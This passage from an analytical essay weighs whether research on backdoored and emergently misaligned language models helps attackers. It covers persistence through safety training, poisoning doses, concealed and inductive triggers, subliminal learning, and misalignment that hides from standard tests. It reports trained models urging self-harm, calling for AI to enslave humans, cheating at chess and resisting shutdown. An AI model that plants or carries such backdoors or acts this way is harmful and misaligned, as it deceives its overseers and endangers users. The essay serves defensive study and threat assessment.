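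Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a poisoned customer-service agent. The agent's task completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. They explain that the training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and never showed it the trigger, so nothing discouraged the leak. The same explanation fits the flat figures in the last column of the table.

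Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor from the programming agents but barely affected the others. Supplier control and model size don't readily explain the difference, because the suppliers in both studies had complete control of the models they released, and the models were of similar size. The tasks, the clean data and the amount of training all differed, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

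### What each attacker had to control

Each of the replication's three 70B models learned its backdoor from about 470,000 examples, in training that updated every parameter. Even the 8B model whose backdoor persisted had about 100,000. The answers in the 70B models' examples contained at least 136 million tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. That is more than 300 times as much text, and the replicators chose all of it. A person slipping documents into somebody else's dataset can't supply or control that much.

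| Attacker | Control in the experiment | Backdoor after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Insider at an AI company (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) | The whole model, just before safety training | Survived in the largest models |
| Supplier of a tampered model (Llama replication) | The whole model, after the developer's safety training | Four of five survived ordinary answers, one survived pirate answers |
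| Supplier of a tampered model (Boisvert and colleagues) | The whole model | Above 90% |
| Supplier of a tampered model (Zhan and colleagues) | The whole model | 7–20% |
| Author of web text (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.1% of pre-training data | Gibberish and prompt-leaking persisted, harmful compliance did not |
| Author of web text (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | Not tested |
| Contributor of fine-tuning data (Souly and colleagues) | 90 or 180 of 10,000 examples | Below 30% after 100 or more opposing examples |

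The supplier of a tampered model is the outsider with the best prospects. This attacker needs computing power and a victim willing to download the result, but no access to anyone's training data. The Llama replication is in one respect a better guide to this threat than the 2024 paper, because it started from a finished, safety-trained model that anyone can download. (The replicators have released their backdoored versions too.)

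### Would the headline have helped an attacker?

The replicators claim that Hubinger's team left out some kinds of training that would have worked, not that the 2024 paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoors, which only Anthropic could check. They also conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the paper suggests.

The January 2024 result showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, which some attackers may have doubted, and later experiments have confirmed it. This would have been most useful to a supplier of tampered models, who has enough control to try several versions and test them against likely kinds of retraining before releasing one.

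An attacker who took "backdoors survive safety training" as a forecast would probably have been misled. They would have expected a planted backdoor to keep working nearly every time, but ordinary fine-tuning can reduce that to 7% of the time. They might have distilled deceptive reasoning into the model, which made the backdoor weaker in the replication. They might also have ruled out small models, although one of these was the hardest to fix. Someone planning to slip a few hundred documents into a company's data would have been the most misled, because nobody has shown that a backdoor planted that way survives realistic safety training. These attackers are in the same position as the engineer in the first section, whose chances fell after reading a misleading paper.

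The older papers gave a more accurate forecast, although they tested much milder training. An attacker who expected results as uneven as those Kurita and colleagues reported in 2020 would have been about right.

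## What did the emergent misalignment papers add?

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained chat models to write insecure code and found that the models also became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming. Some answers encouraged users to harm themselves, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nature published their paper in 2026 with its *Peer Review File*, in which one referee expected the finding to inspire new poisoning attacks and another thought earlier research had already explained it.

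Unlike a sleeper agent, an emergently misaligned model misbehaves visibly, but later papers found that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour.

### Insecure code and its controls

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each followed by code with a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Betley and colleagues removed all comments and inspected the variable names so that nothing in the text openly referred to security. They then asked the trained models open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, the trained model gave bad answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%.

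Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, so training on code was not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved if the users in the examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from the intention the code seems to reveal. A programmer probably means harm if they supply flawed code secretly, but not if a teacher asked for it. Referee 2 was sceptical and suggested that the model might simply be responding to the mention of teaching as a strong, reassuring cue in the prompt, without judging whether anyone was being deceived.

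Another control was a "jailbroken" model, which the researchers trained to comply with harmful requests, much as Qi and colleagues did in 2023. It helped people who asked for something harmful, whereas the insecure-code models gave malicious answers to harmless requests. Putting the insecure code in a model's prompt, without any training, did not produce this effect.

### From 3% to 48%

How often the models misbehave depends heavily on the model, the training data and the questions. Betley and colleagues used eight main questions and another 48 that they preregistered, or fixed in advance, to show that the effect was not limited to the first eight. Referee 2 pointed out that on the preregistered questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less.

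The authors replied that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. They added results for the newer GPT-4.1, which misbehaved much more often, and cited a follow-up by James Chua and colleagues (2025), who had measured a rate of 48% for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the best earlier open-weight example, a Qwen coding model trained on insecure code. A third of the Qwen model's answers were incoherent, compared with less than 1% for the models trained on the advice data. They found some effect in all nine models they tried, the smallest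 with half a billion parameters.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, eight main questions | Insecure code | 20% |
| Other models in the first tests, preregistered questions | Insecure code | About 3% or less |
| Qwen 32B coding model | Insecure code | 6% |
| Qwen 32B chat model | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 18–39% |
| Qwen3 32B (Chua and colleagues) | Bad medical, legal or security advice | 5–18% |
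| GPT-4.1 (Chua and colleagues) | Insecure code | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 (Chua and colleagues) | Bad medical, legal or security advice | 40–51% |

A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post thought these results looked more like a failure to replicate. In both the advice data and the test questions, a person asks in plain English what to do. The commenter took the higher rates to mean that bad behaviour spreads easily from one topic of advice to another, while the jump from code to conversation remains hard. The commenter also noted that on the preregistered questions GPT-4o's rate was only 5.7%, about the same as the jailbroken model's 5.2%. Turner and colleagues replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme or a murder is a large jump, even if both are advice.

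The commenter was right that form matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same content as requests for advice and as programming tasks, and found that the programming version produced about half as much misalignment on average. But the 48% for GPT-4.1 suggests that misalignment can also transfer strongly from code to conversation, at least in a stronger model.

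### Did research on refusals already explain it?

Referee 1 found it very surprising that training on insecure code led to expressions of hatred for humanity. Most data used for poisoning is artificial, whereas insecure code is a meaningful category that often occurs naturally. The referee could imagine the paper leading to a range of simple poisoning attacks that use such categories.

Referee 2 called the observations original but of questionable significance, and objected more strongly after the first revision. The objection rested on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations made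 it stop refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. If a single direction controls refusals on every subject, it would be unsurprising that training on one subject can stop the model refusing on all of them.

Referee 2 also thought that the result could be explained by goal misgeneralisation, a known failure in which a system learns an objective that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. If either explanation is right, a well-read attacker could have predicted emergent misalignment in 2024, and the paper gave attackers little additional help.

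Betley and colleagues replied that the referee had confused misuse with misalignment. Refusals protect against users who want to do harm, but their models were harmful to users with no such intent. They also denied that the models were pursuing an objective, because the bad behaviour was too varied and it made no important difference whether the model was told in a question that it would gain or lose points.

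Later experiments support one part of Referee 2's argument, that narrow training can weaken refusals in general. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained a small Mistral model to stop refusing requests in one category, which they called safety. Its refusals in that category fell from 94% to 37%, but they also fell from 67% to 10% for cybersecurity and from 96.5% to 39.5% for questions about bias. Training aimed at cybersecurity spread less widely, lowering safety refusals to 64% and hardly affecting those about bias. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal use somewhat different directions in a model's activations but share a large common component. Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals and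 did not test whether the models gave hostile answers to harmless questions.

Other evidence also suggests that losing refusals does not cause the hostility. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave emergently misaligned models a standard test of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment. They concluded that the training mostly affects answers to harmless questions. Hostility and loss of refusals can therefore occur separately, and a hostile model can still refuse most harmful requests.

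The two conditions can be hard to tell apart when the effect is weak. For example, GPT-4o had nearly equal rates in both on the preregistered questions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment training weakens internal features related to safety and strengthens others related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation.

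### Personas and predictability

Wang and colleagues proposed their own explanation. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from an unpleasant character. Making that character more prominent therefore reduces the model's error on the bad training examples, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

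To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the training also weakens some features linked to helpful assistant behaviour, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour.

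Li and colleagues rejected the idea that the model simply takes on an evil character. They thought the bad behaviour spreads according to how similar a question is to the training data. For each test question, they measured

distance = 1 − (x · μ) / (|x| |μ|)

where x is the list of activations that the question produces in the model before the harmful training, and μ is the average of those lists over the training prompts. The distance is zero if the two lists point in the same direction, and grows as they diverge.

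They then trained the models and had another model grade how evil each answer was. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 means that evilness always fell as distance rose. An ordinary model instructed to be evil showed no such pattern on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations before training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

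Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, so their method would predict individual answers less well. Still, the result makes emergent misalignment look like ordinary generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned to whatever most resembles the training data. This partly supports Referee 2, who said the effect needed no special explanation.

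Li and colleagues published their account about a year and a half after the discovery, knowing what they had to explain, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the effect. According to Turner and colleagues, experts surveyed by Betley's team before the results were announced found them highly unexpected. An attacker who had read only the earlier papers would probably have been just as surprised. The training method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the new information was that the effect is possible at all.

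### How useful is it as an attack?

Referee 2 also asked about a more realistic case, in which only a small share of the training data is bad. Betley and colleagues had not tested this, but Wang and colleagues had, by varying the proportion of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. With insecure code, 75% of the examples (4,500) had to be bad before GPT-4o became even mildly misaligned, but with bad health advice, 25% (1,500) was enough.

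Harmful fine-tuning needs far fewer examples. Qi and colleagues used only ten, with no good data mixed in, and Bowen and colleagues got models to comply with harmful requests using data that was at most 2% harmful. Someone who contributes to another organisation's training data would rarely control a quarter of it, let alone three-quarters.

Wang and colleagues warn that their figures are "not a lower bound", because earlier poisoning research had changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data. The thresholds also depend on how one measures misalignment, and Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than the original one. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. A defender with access to the model's activations could use this as an early warning.

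Even with enough data, an attacker would get an unreliable result. Someone who wants help with a crime needs a model that complies with harmful requests, and emergent misalignment hardly affects compliance. It might suit a saboteur who wants to embarrass a company or hurt its users, but a chatbot that recommends robbing banks would soon attract attention, and the saboteur can't choose what the model will say or to whom. A conventional backdoor gives much more control over both.

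The training data may be harder to recognise as harmful, which is its main advantage for an attacker. Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's checks on customers' fine-tuning data did not flag theirs, although its checks in 2023 had also let through Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples.

### A hundred good examples

The effect also seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls this "emergent re-alignment", because good behaviour in one area also spreads to others. Correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

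However, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggested that good data from an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while good data from the same subject does more to undo the original training.

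Rao and colleagues questioned how quickly such recoveries happen. They trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it then stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and this difference explained much of the result. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

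This result makes OpenAI's figure of 120 examples a poor guide to how much good data a repair will need in general. It does not refute the figure, because it came from a different model and different data. The prospects still look bad for an attacker, since a victim who downloads a misaligned model and fine-tunes it on good data may repair it by accident.

### When the remedy hides the problem

In their replies to Referee 2, Betley and colleagues cited Wang's results as evidence that developers could protect a model by mixing benign examples into its training data or by training it on them afterwards. In April 2026, several of the same researchers reported in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) that a model treated in either way could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembled the original bad training data.

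In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the questions were reworded to mention the sea or fishing. When the question was about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

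They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without a prompt that resembled the coding data. The table includes two other remedies: training on benign conversations afterwards, and rewriting the training requests so that the user asks for insecure code to use in teaching.

| Remedy | Model | Standard questions | With a cue from the training data |
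|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing, with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 benign conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Requests reframed as teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit the bad examples by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in contexts like those of the examples. Training on benign conversations discourages the general change but not the narrower one, because the conversations show the model behaving well in ordinary contexts and contain nothing that looks like the coding data. Safety training left the backdoors of 2024 in place for a similar reason, but in this case nobody had planted one. The misbehaviour is also broad, so a cue related to coding can bring out extreme opinions or dangerous advice on other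 subjects.

The teaching results also change the interpretation of one of the original controls. Models trained on code framed as teaching material had behaved well, which Betley and colleagues took as a sign that the apparent intention behind the code matters. It probably does, since these models do behave well on ordinary questions. But the framing did not make the training harmless for GPT-4.1, which learned to misbehave when a prompt mentioned a class. GPT-4o did so at a rate of only 0.3%. Referee 2 had suggested that the models were responding to cues in the prompt, and this experiment makes that more plausible.

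Developers already use a more deliberate version of reframing, called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and doesn't show it when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found that this can also leave misbehaviour that a cue can trigger. The instruction itself triggered the misbehaviour, as did some harmless prompts that resembled the instruction and, in one experiment, prompts that meant the opposite.

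The problem was smaller when the training was closer to what leading developers do. In one test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, but 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem even more in another model. Anthropic has reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, where models train on their own answers and reason before giving them.

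### What the hidden version changes

Conditional misalignment makes the dose figures less reassuring. Wang and colleagues found no misalignment from insecure code until most of the data was bad, but they tested only with standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues tested with a suitable cue and detected some misalignment when 5% of the data was insecure code. A poisoner could plausibly control that much of a fine-tuning dataset, and the victim's usual tests would miss the misalignment.

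The results after further training are more encouraging for defenders. After training on 10,000 benign conversations, GPT-4o misbehaved in only 0.41% of cued answers, far less often than the largest models in *Sleeper Agents* did after safety training. Conditional misalignment is therefore poor evidence that hidden misbehaviour generally persists, although even this rate could matter in a product with millions of users.

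Emergent misalignment is also a much worse way to plant a backdoor than the older methods, which let the attacker choose both the trigger and the behaviour. The misaligned behaviour appears in a minority of answers, and the researchers could not always predict which prompts would produce it. An attacker seeking a reliable backdoor would learn more from the literature of 2017 to 2023.

The emergent misalignment papers mostly added information about defence. A developer who finds and dilutes bad data in a training set may get clean test results from a model that has an accidental backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues recommend testing with prompts that resemble the bad data, but this works only if the developer knows which data was bad.

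Dilution can even make matters worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that bad examples with little effect on their own can produce hidden misbehaviour once a developer adds clean examples of a similar kind. They suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. When all the training data shares a feature, nothing in the data links the bad behaviour to that feature in particular, but the link becomes easy to learn once clean examples without the feature are added. A company that checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then end up with a backdoored model after combining the dataset with the rest of its data.

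## Was it known that harmless-looking data can plant misbehaviour?

A reviewer who knew the subject could spot insecure code or poisonous recipes in training data. Two papers from 2025 describe less obvious data that still changes a model's character. In one, a model picked up another model's preferences from lists of numbers. In the other, a model trained on outdated bird names began answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century. If any of the misalignment research gave attackers a new idea, it is probably that data like this can change a model, because inspecting the data is a common defence against poisoning. Attackers had, however, already been hiding poisoned data from reviewers for years.

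### What the older attacks hid

Anyone who compared each picture with its label would have caught the mislabelled images in *BadNets*. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) removed that weakness with a clean-label attack, in which the altered image still looks ordinary and whoever labels it gives it the correct label. Training on it still makes the network misclassify one particular image the attacker has chosen, while overall performance stays the same. A single altered image could do this when the victim was adapting an existing network, but the attack took about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

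Zhu (2019) pointed out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that researchers had demonstrated early clean-label attacks only where the attacker knew everything about the victim's model, and set out to attack unknown models instead. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first such attack to succeed against networks that the victim trains from scratch.

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues added 50 examples to the training set of a model that judges whether a text is positive. The model then frequently judged texts containing "James Bond" positive. None of the 50 examples mentioned him, so searching the data for the trigger would not have found them. Wan and colleagues used the same phrase in 2023, but left it visible in the data. Wallace and colleagues also used a similar attack to make a translation model turn "iced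 coffee" into "hot coffee". They proposed three defences, which reduce accuracy somewhat or require extra human labour.

*TrojanPuzzle* (2023) describes an attack on code-suggestion models. To hide the harmful output, the attack leaves part of the insecure code out of the poisoned files, so a scanner looking for the complete code would not find it. The model learns to fill in the missing part from the programmer's own code.

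### Owls in lists of numbers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Developers often use it because it passes on abilities efficiently. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits that are not mentioned in the teacher's output. They named this subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They gave the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded anything that referred to the trait and trained the student on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers from a teacher without the trait. They then asked both students questions such as what their favourite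 animal is.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, student models of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Broadly misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose could also pass a trait from a teacher model to its students. The teachers paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, and another model removed any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral one. When the sentences were faithfully paraphrased insults about dolphins, the increase was 18 points. The effect was smaller for eagles, tiny for elephants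 and wolves, and statistically undetectable for owls.

There was one important restriction. The preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a fixed shift in the teacher's activations:

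v = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral instruction

This shift makes the teacher prefer owls and slightly changes which numbers it generates. A student with the same starting weights can learn to reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. A different model represents owls differently, so learning to imitate the numbers doesn't give it that preference.

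To test this, Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift in the teacher but left the instruction in place, and students trained on the resulting numbers picked up almost none of the preference. The account also predicts when transfer will fail. For four animals, adding v directly to an ordinary model didn't make the model name the animal, and students didn't pick up the preference from numbers either.

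### A pattern that no example states

The bird names come from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes another of its results, in which a model that had learned only to pair numbers with cities began producing German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted. *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), mentions a third, in which facts about Hitler gave the model a Hitler persona.

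This differs from subliminal learning because the content of the examples matters. A model could memorise each old bird name separately, or it could become more inclined to write as people did when those names were in use, which would help with all of them at once. The examples contain no instruction to write this way, but the names all come from the same period.

An inductive backdoor applies the same idea to triggers. The training data for an ordinary backdoor shows the trigger together with the behaviour, whereas with an inductive backdoor the model infers the trigger or the behaviour from a pattern across many examples. Searching the data for the trigger might therefore turn up nothing. That was already true of the "James Bond" attack in 2020, but that attack required the attacker to calculate the poisoned examples.

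### Calculated poison and generalisation

The attackers who poisoned image classifiers were solving a mathematical problem. Let D be the victim's own data, P the poisoned examples, and θ(P) the weights that result from training on both. The attacker looks for

the P that minimises L(θ(P))

where L measures how far the trained model is from making the attacker's chosen mistake. Every change to P changes the training, so an exact solution would mean retraining the model again and again. *MetaPoison* describes this as intractable for deep networks, which is why attackers relied on approximations. The reward for all this work was precision, since the attacker could pick the image or phrase and the error that went with it.

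The newer results rely on how the model itself learns from the data, either because the examples share a meaning or because teacher and student share parameters. Researchers therefore did not have to calculate which bird names to use.

| Work | What an inspector would not find | Source of the effect | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | A wrong label | Calculated changes to an image | One chosen mistake |
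| Wallace and colleagues | The trigger phrase | Calculated example texts | A chosen response to the phrase |
| *TrojanPuzzle* | Part of the insecure code | A substitution pattern | Chosen insecure code |
| Cloud and colleagues, 2025 | Any mention of the trait | Parameters shared with the teacher | A preference or general disposition |
| Betley and colleagues, 2025 | An example of the eventual behaviour | Something the examples have in common | A persona, sometimes only after a trigger |

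*TrojanPuzzle* doesn't fit the division neatly, since it already relied on the model to generalise from a pattern. But like the other older attacks, it planted a particular response. An attacker who had read all of these papers would still have had little reason to expect that harmless-looking examples could change a model's overall behaviour.

### How reliable are the effects?

Subliminal learning is real but unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in a Qwen model, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In the most striking case, a Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. Yet students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison student did. The training also reduced the Qwen students' share of valid answers to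 the animal questions from about 99% to about half, which a developer might well notice.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning depends heavily on how the victim trains the model. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even with LoRA, the effect usually faded if the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) differed from the one used in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the training prompt but in only 13% with no system prompt, not far above the 9% for an untrained model.

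The effect is also hard to target. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that traits similar to the teacher's often gained more than the teacher's own trait. Someone trying to promote one city might promote a similar one instead.

More complicated behaviour can also pass through harmless-looking data, at least in part. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. However, both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next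 tokens, whereas an attacker who slips text into a dataset supplies only the text. A second version of the French backdoor did pass through text alone, but the training used 4.5 million number sequences.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of data that works through its meaning. The paper presents 6,575 small datasets that look more or less like ordinary training material but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. Of these datasets, 72% also worked on all five other models tested, as did 53% of those whose effects were hardest to foresee.

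In these figures, a dataset counted as working if it raised the behaviour detectably above its normal rate, and the resulting rates were often modest. Some datasets did not have the same effect when the researchers trained on them again. Most datasets also changed behaviours other than the intended one.

How a trained behaviour will spread seems only partly predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models on openly harmful medical advice. The models' rate of unsafe answers about medicine largely determined their rate on other subjects, and this relationship was much the same across several model families. But Li and colleagues, who argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, found that their simple distance measure could not predict what happened when they paraphrased the prompts or added random tokens. An attacker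 could probably predict the overall change in a model's behaviour better than its answer to any particular question.

### Can a defender filter the data or train the trait away?

Inspecting the training data is a poor defence against subliminal learning. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from an ordinary teacher's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Draganov and colleagues tested a variant that transferred between unrelated models and got past every data filter they tried, although audits of the trained model sometimes caught it.

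People are not much better at foreseeing the effects of meaningful data. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers some of their datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers gave an acceptable answer 63% of the time, but guessing would have scored 50% because many datasets caused several behaviours. A leading AI model scored 86%. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the AI model 57% and guessing 12.5%. Automated screening therefore looks more promising than human review but would still miss a lot.

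A defender can do more by checking where the data came from. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping track of which model generated it and testing that model for unwanted traits. If a company learns that its lists of numbers came from a model strongly biased towards a certain politician, it can reject them without finding anything wrong with the numbers themselves.

Changing the training can also help. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

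total loss = error on the training examples + λ × (distance from the original model's predictions)

The weight λ starts high and falls to zero, so the student stays close to the original at first and can move further from it later. With number sequences, this cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With worked solutions to mathematics problems, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the average gain in mathematics fell only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2. One model, Llama, lost about seven points of its gain. Paraphrasing the data and freezing the early layers worked less consistently.

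There is much less evidence on whether these traits would survive later safety training. Yanagisawa and colleagues saw some preferences rise sharply and then disappear during a single training run, which gives little reason to think they would last. The personas may be harder to remove. In their work on conditional misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting hid the Hitler persona without removing it. But inoculation prompting is applied during the harmful training, so this result doesn't show what separate safety training would do afterwards.

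### What could an outsider do with this?

The most plausible attacker publishes a large collection of model-written training examples. To use ordinary subliminal learning, the attacker must guess which base model the victims will start from. That is feasible because so many people build on a few public models, but the victims must also train in a way that transmits the trait. Anyone who uses the examples to train a different base model would probably not pick up the trait.

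The variant in *Phantom Transfer* removes much of that protection. However, in most of the paper's tests the attacker supplied the entire training set, and the attack's success depended on what share of the data was poisoned. Someone who contributes a few hundred examples to another person's dataset is unlikely to reach a large share.

For most purposes, such an attacker would do better with the methods of 2023. Yan and colleagues needed only a few dozen poisoned examples to make a model negative about Joe Biden, and they chose both the subject and the slant. But those examples were visibly biased, and filtering could sometimes remove them. The newer methods therefore offer an advantage mainly against a victim who screens the data carefully but doesn't test the finished model for the trait.

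Data that works through its meaning doesn't require a shared base model, but the attacker has less control over the result. Ye and colleagues recovered some of that control by searching for datasets that produce a behaviour chosen in advance. This search requires training and testing a great many models, so it suits a specialist team better than the competent newcomer who usually gains most from a publication. Their datasets are also tiny compared with the ones companies use, and a larger mixture might eliminate the effect. It might equally strengthen the effect, since Clarke and colleagues found that bad examples did little until a developer added clean ones.

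## Do attention and released models help attackers more than new techniques do?

A paper with no new method can still help attackers. It may lead people to try an attack that has been possible for years, or come with a dataset or trained model that attackers would otherwise have to make themselves. Publicity and released models also help defenders, and there is better evidence that those from the misalignment papers have helped defenders than that they have helped attackers.

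### More attempts at an old attack

The uplift formula gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. To include the effect of attention, multiply by the number of attempts:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds

How much attention helps attackers depends heavily on the skill of the people it attracts. In the first section's invented example, ten competent engineers each have a 20% chance of planting a working backdoor, so two succeed on average. A paper that raises their chance to 32% adds 1.2 successes. A paper that teaches no new technique but persuades another ten such engineers to try adds two. If it attracts only novices, who have a 1% chance each, it would have to attract 120 of them to add 1.2 successes.

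*Sleeper Agents* may have had this effect on people who assumed that safety training would remove anything they planted in a chat model. This is conjecture, as is the idea that the emergent misalignment papers have inspired real attacks. The best available comparison is the October 2025 poisoning study in which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. It was not a model organism study, but its publicity is easier to follow.

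Fortune (2025) covered the study that month. One person in the article worried about a different attack, which would make a model slightly less helpful to a particular group of people, because users would notice this less easily than a model that stops working. News coverage can therefore spread ideas that the researchers never tested. In April 2026, an article in Stuff (2026) presented data poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience and claimed that 250 documents could compromise models of any size. An activist who relied on that claim would have expected more than the study supports. Souly and colleagues had tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and according to Anthropic's announcement of the study, it is unclear whether larger models or more harmful behaviours would follow the same pattern.

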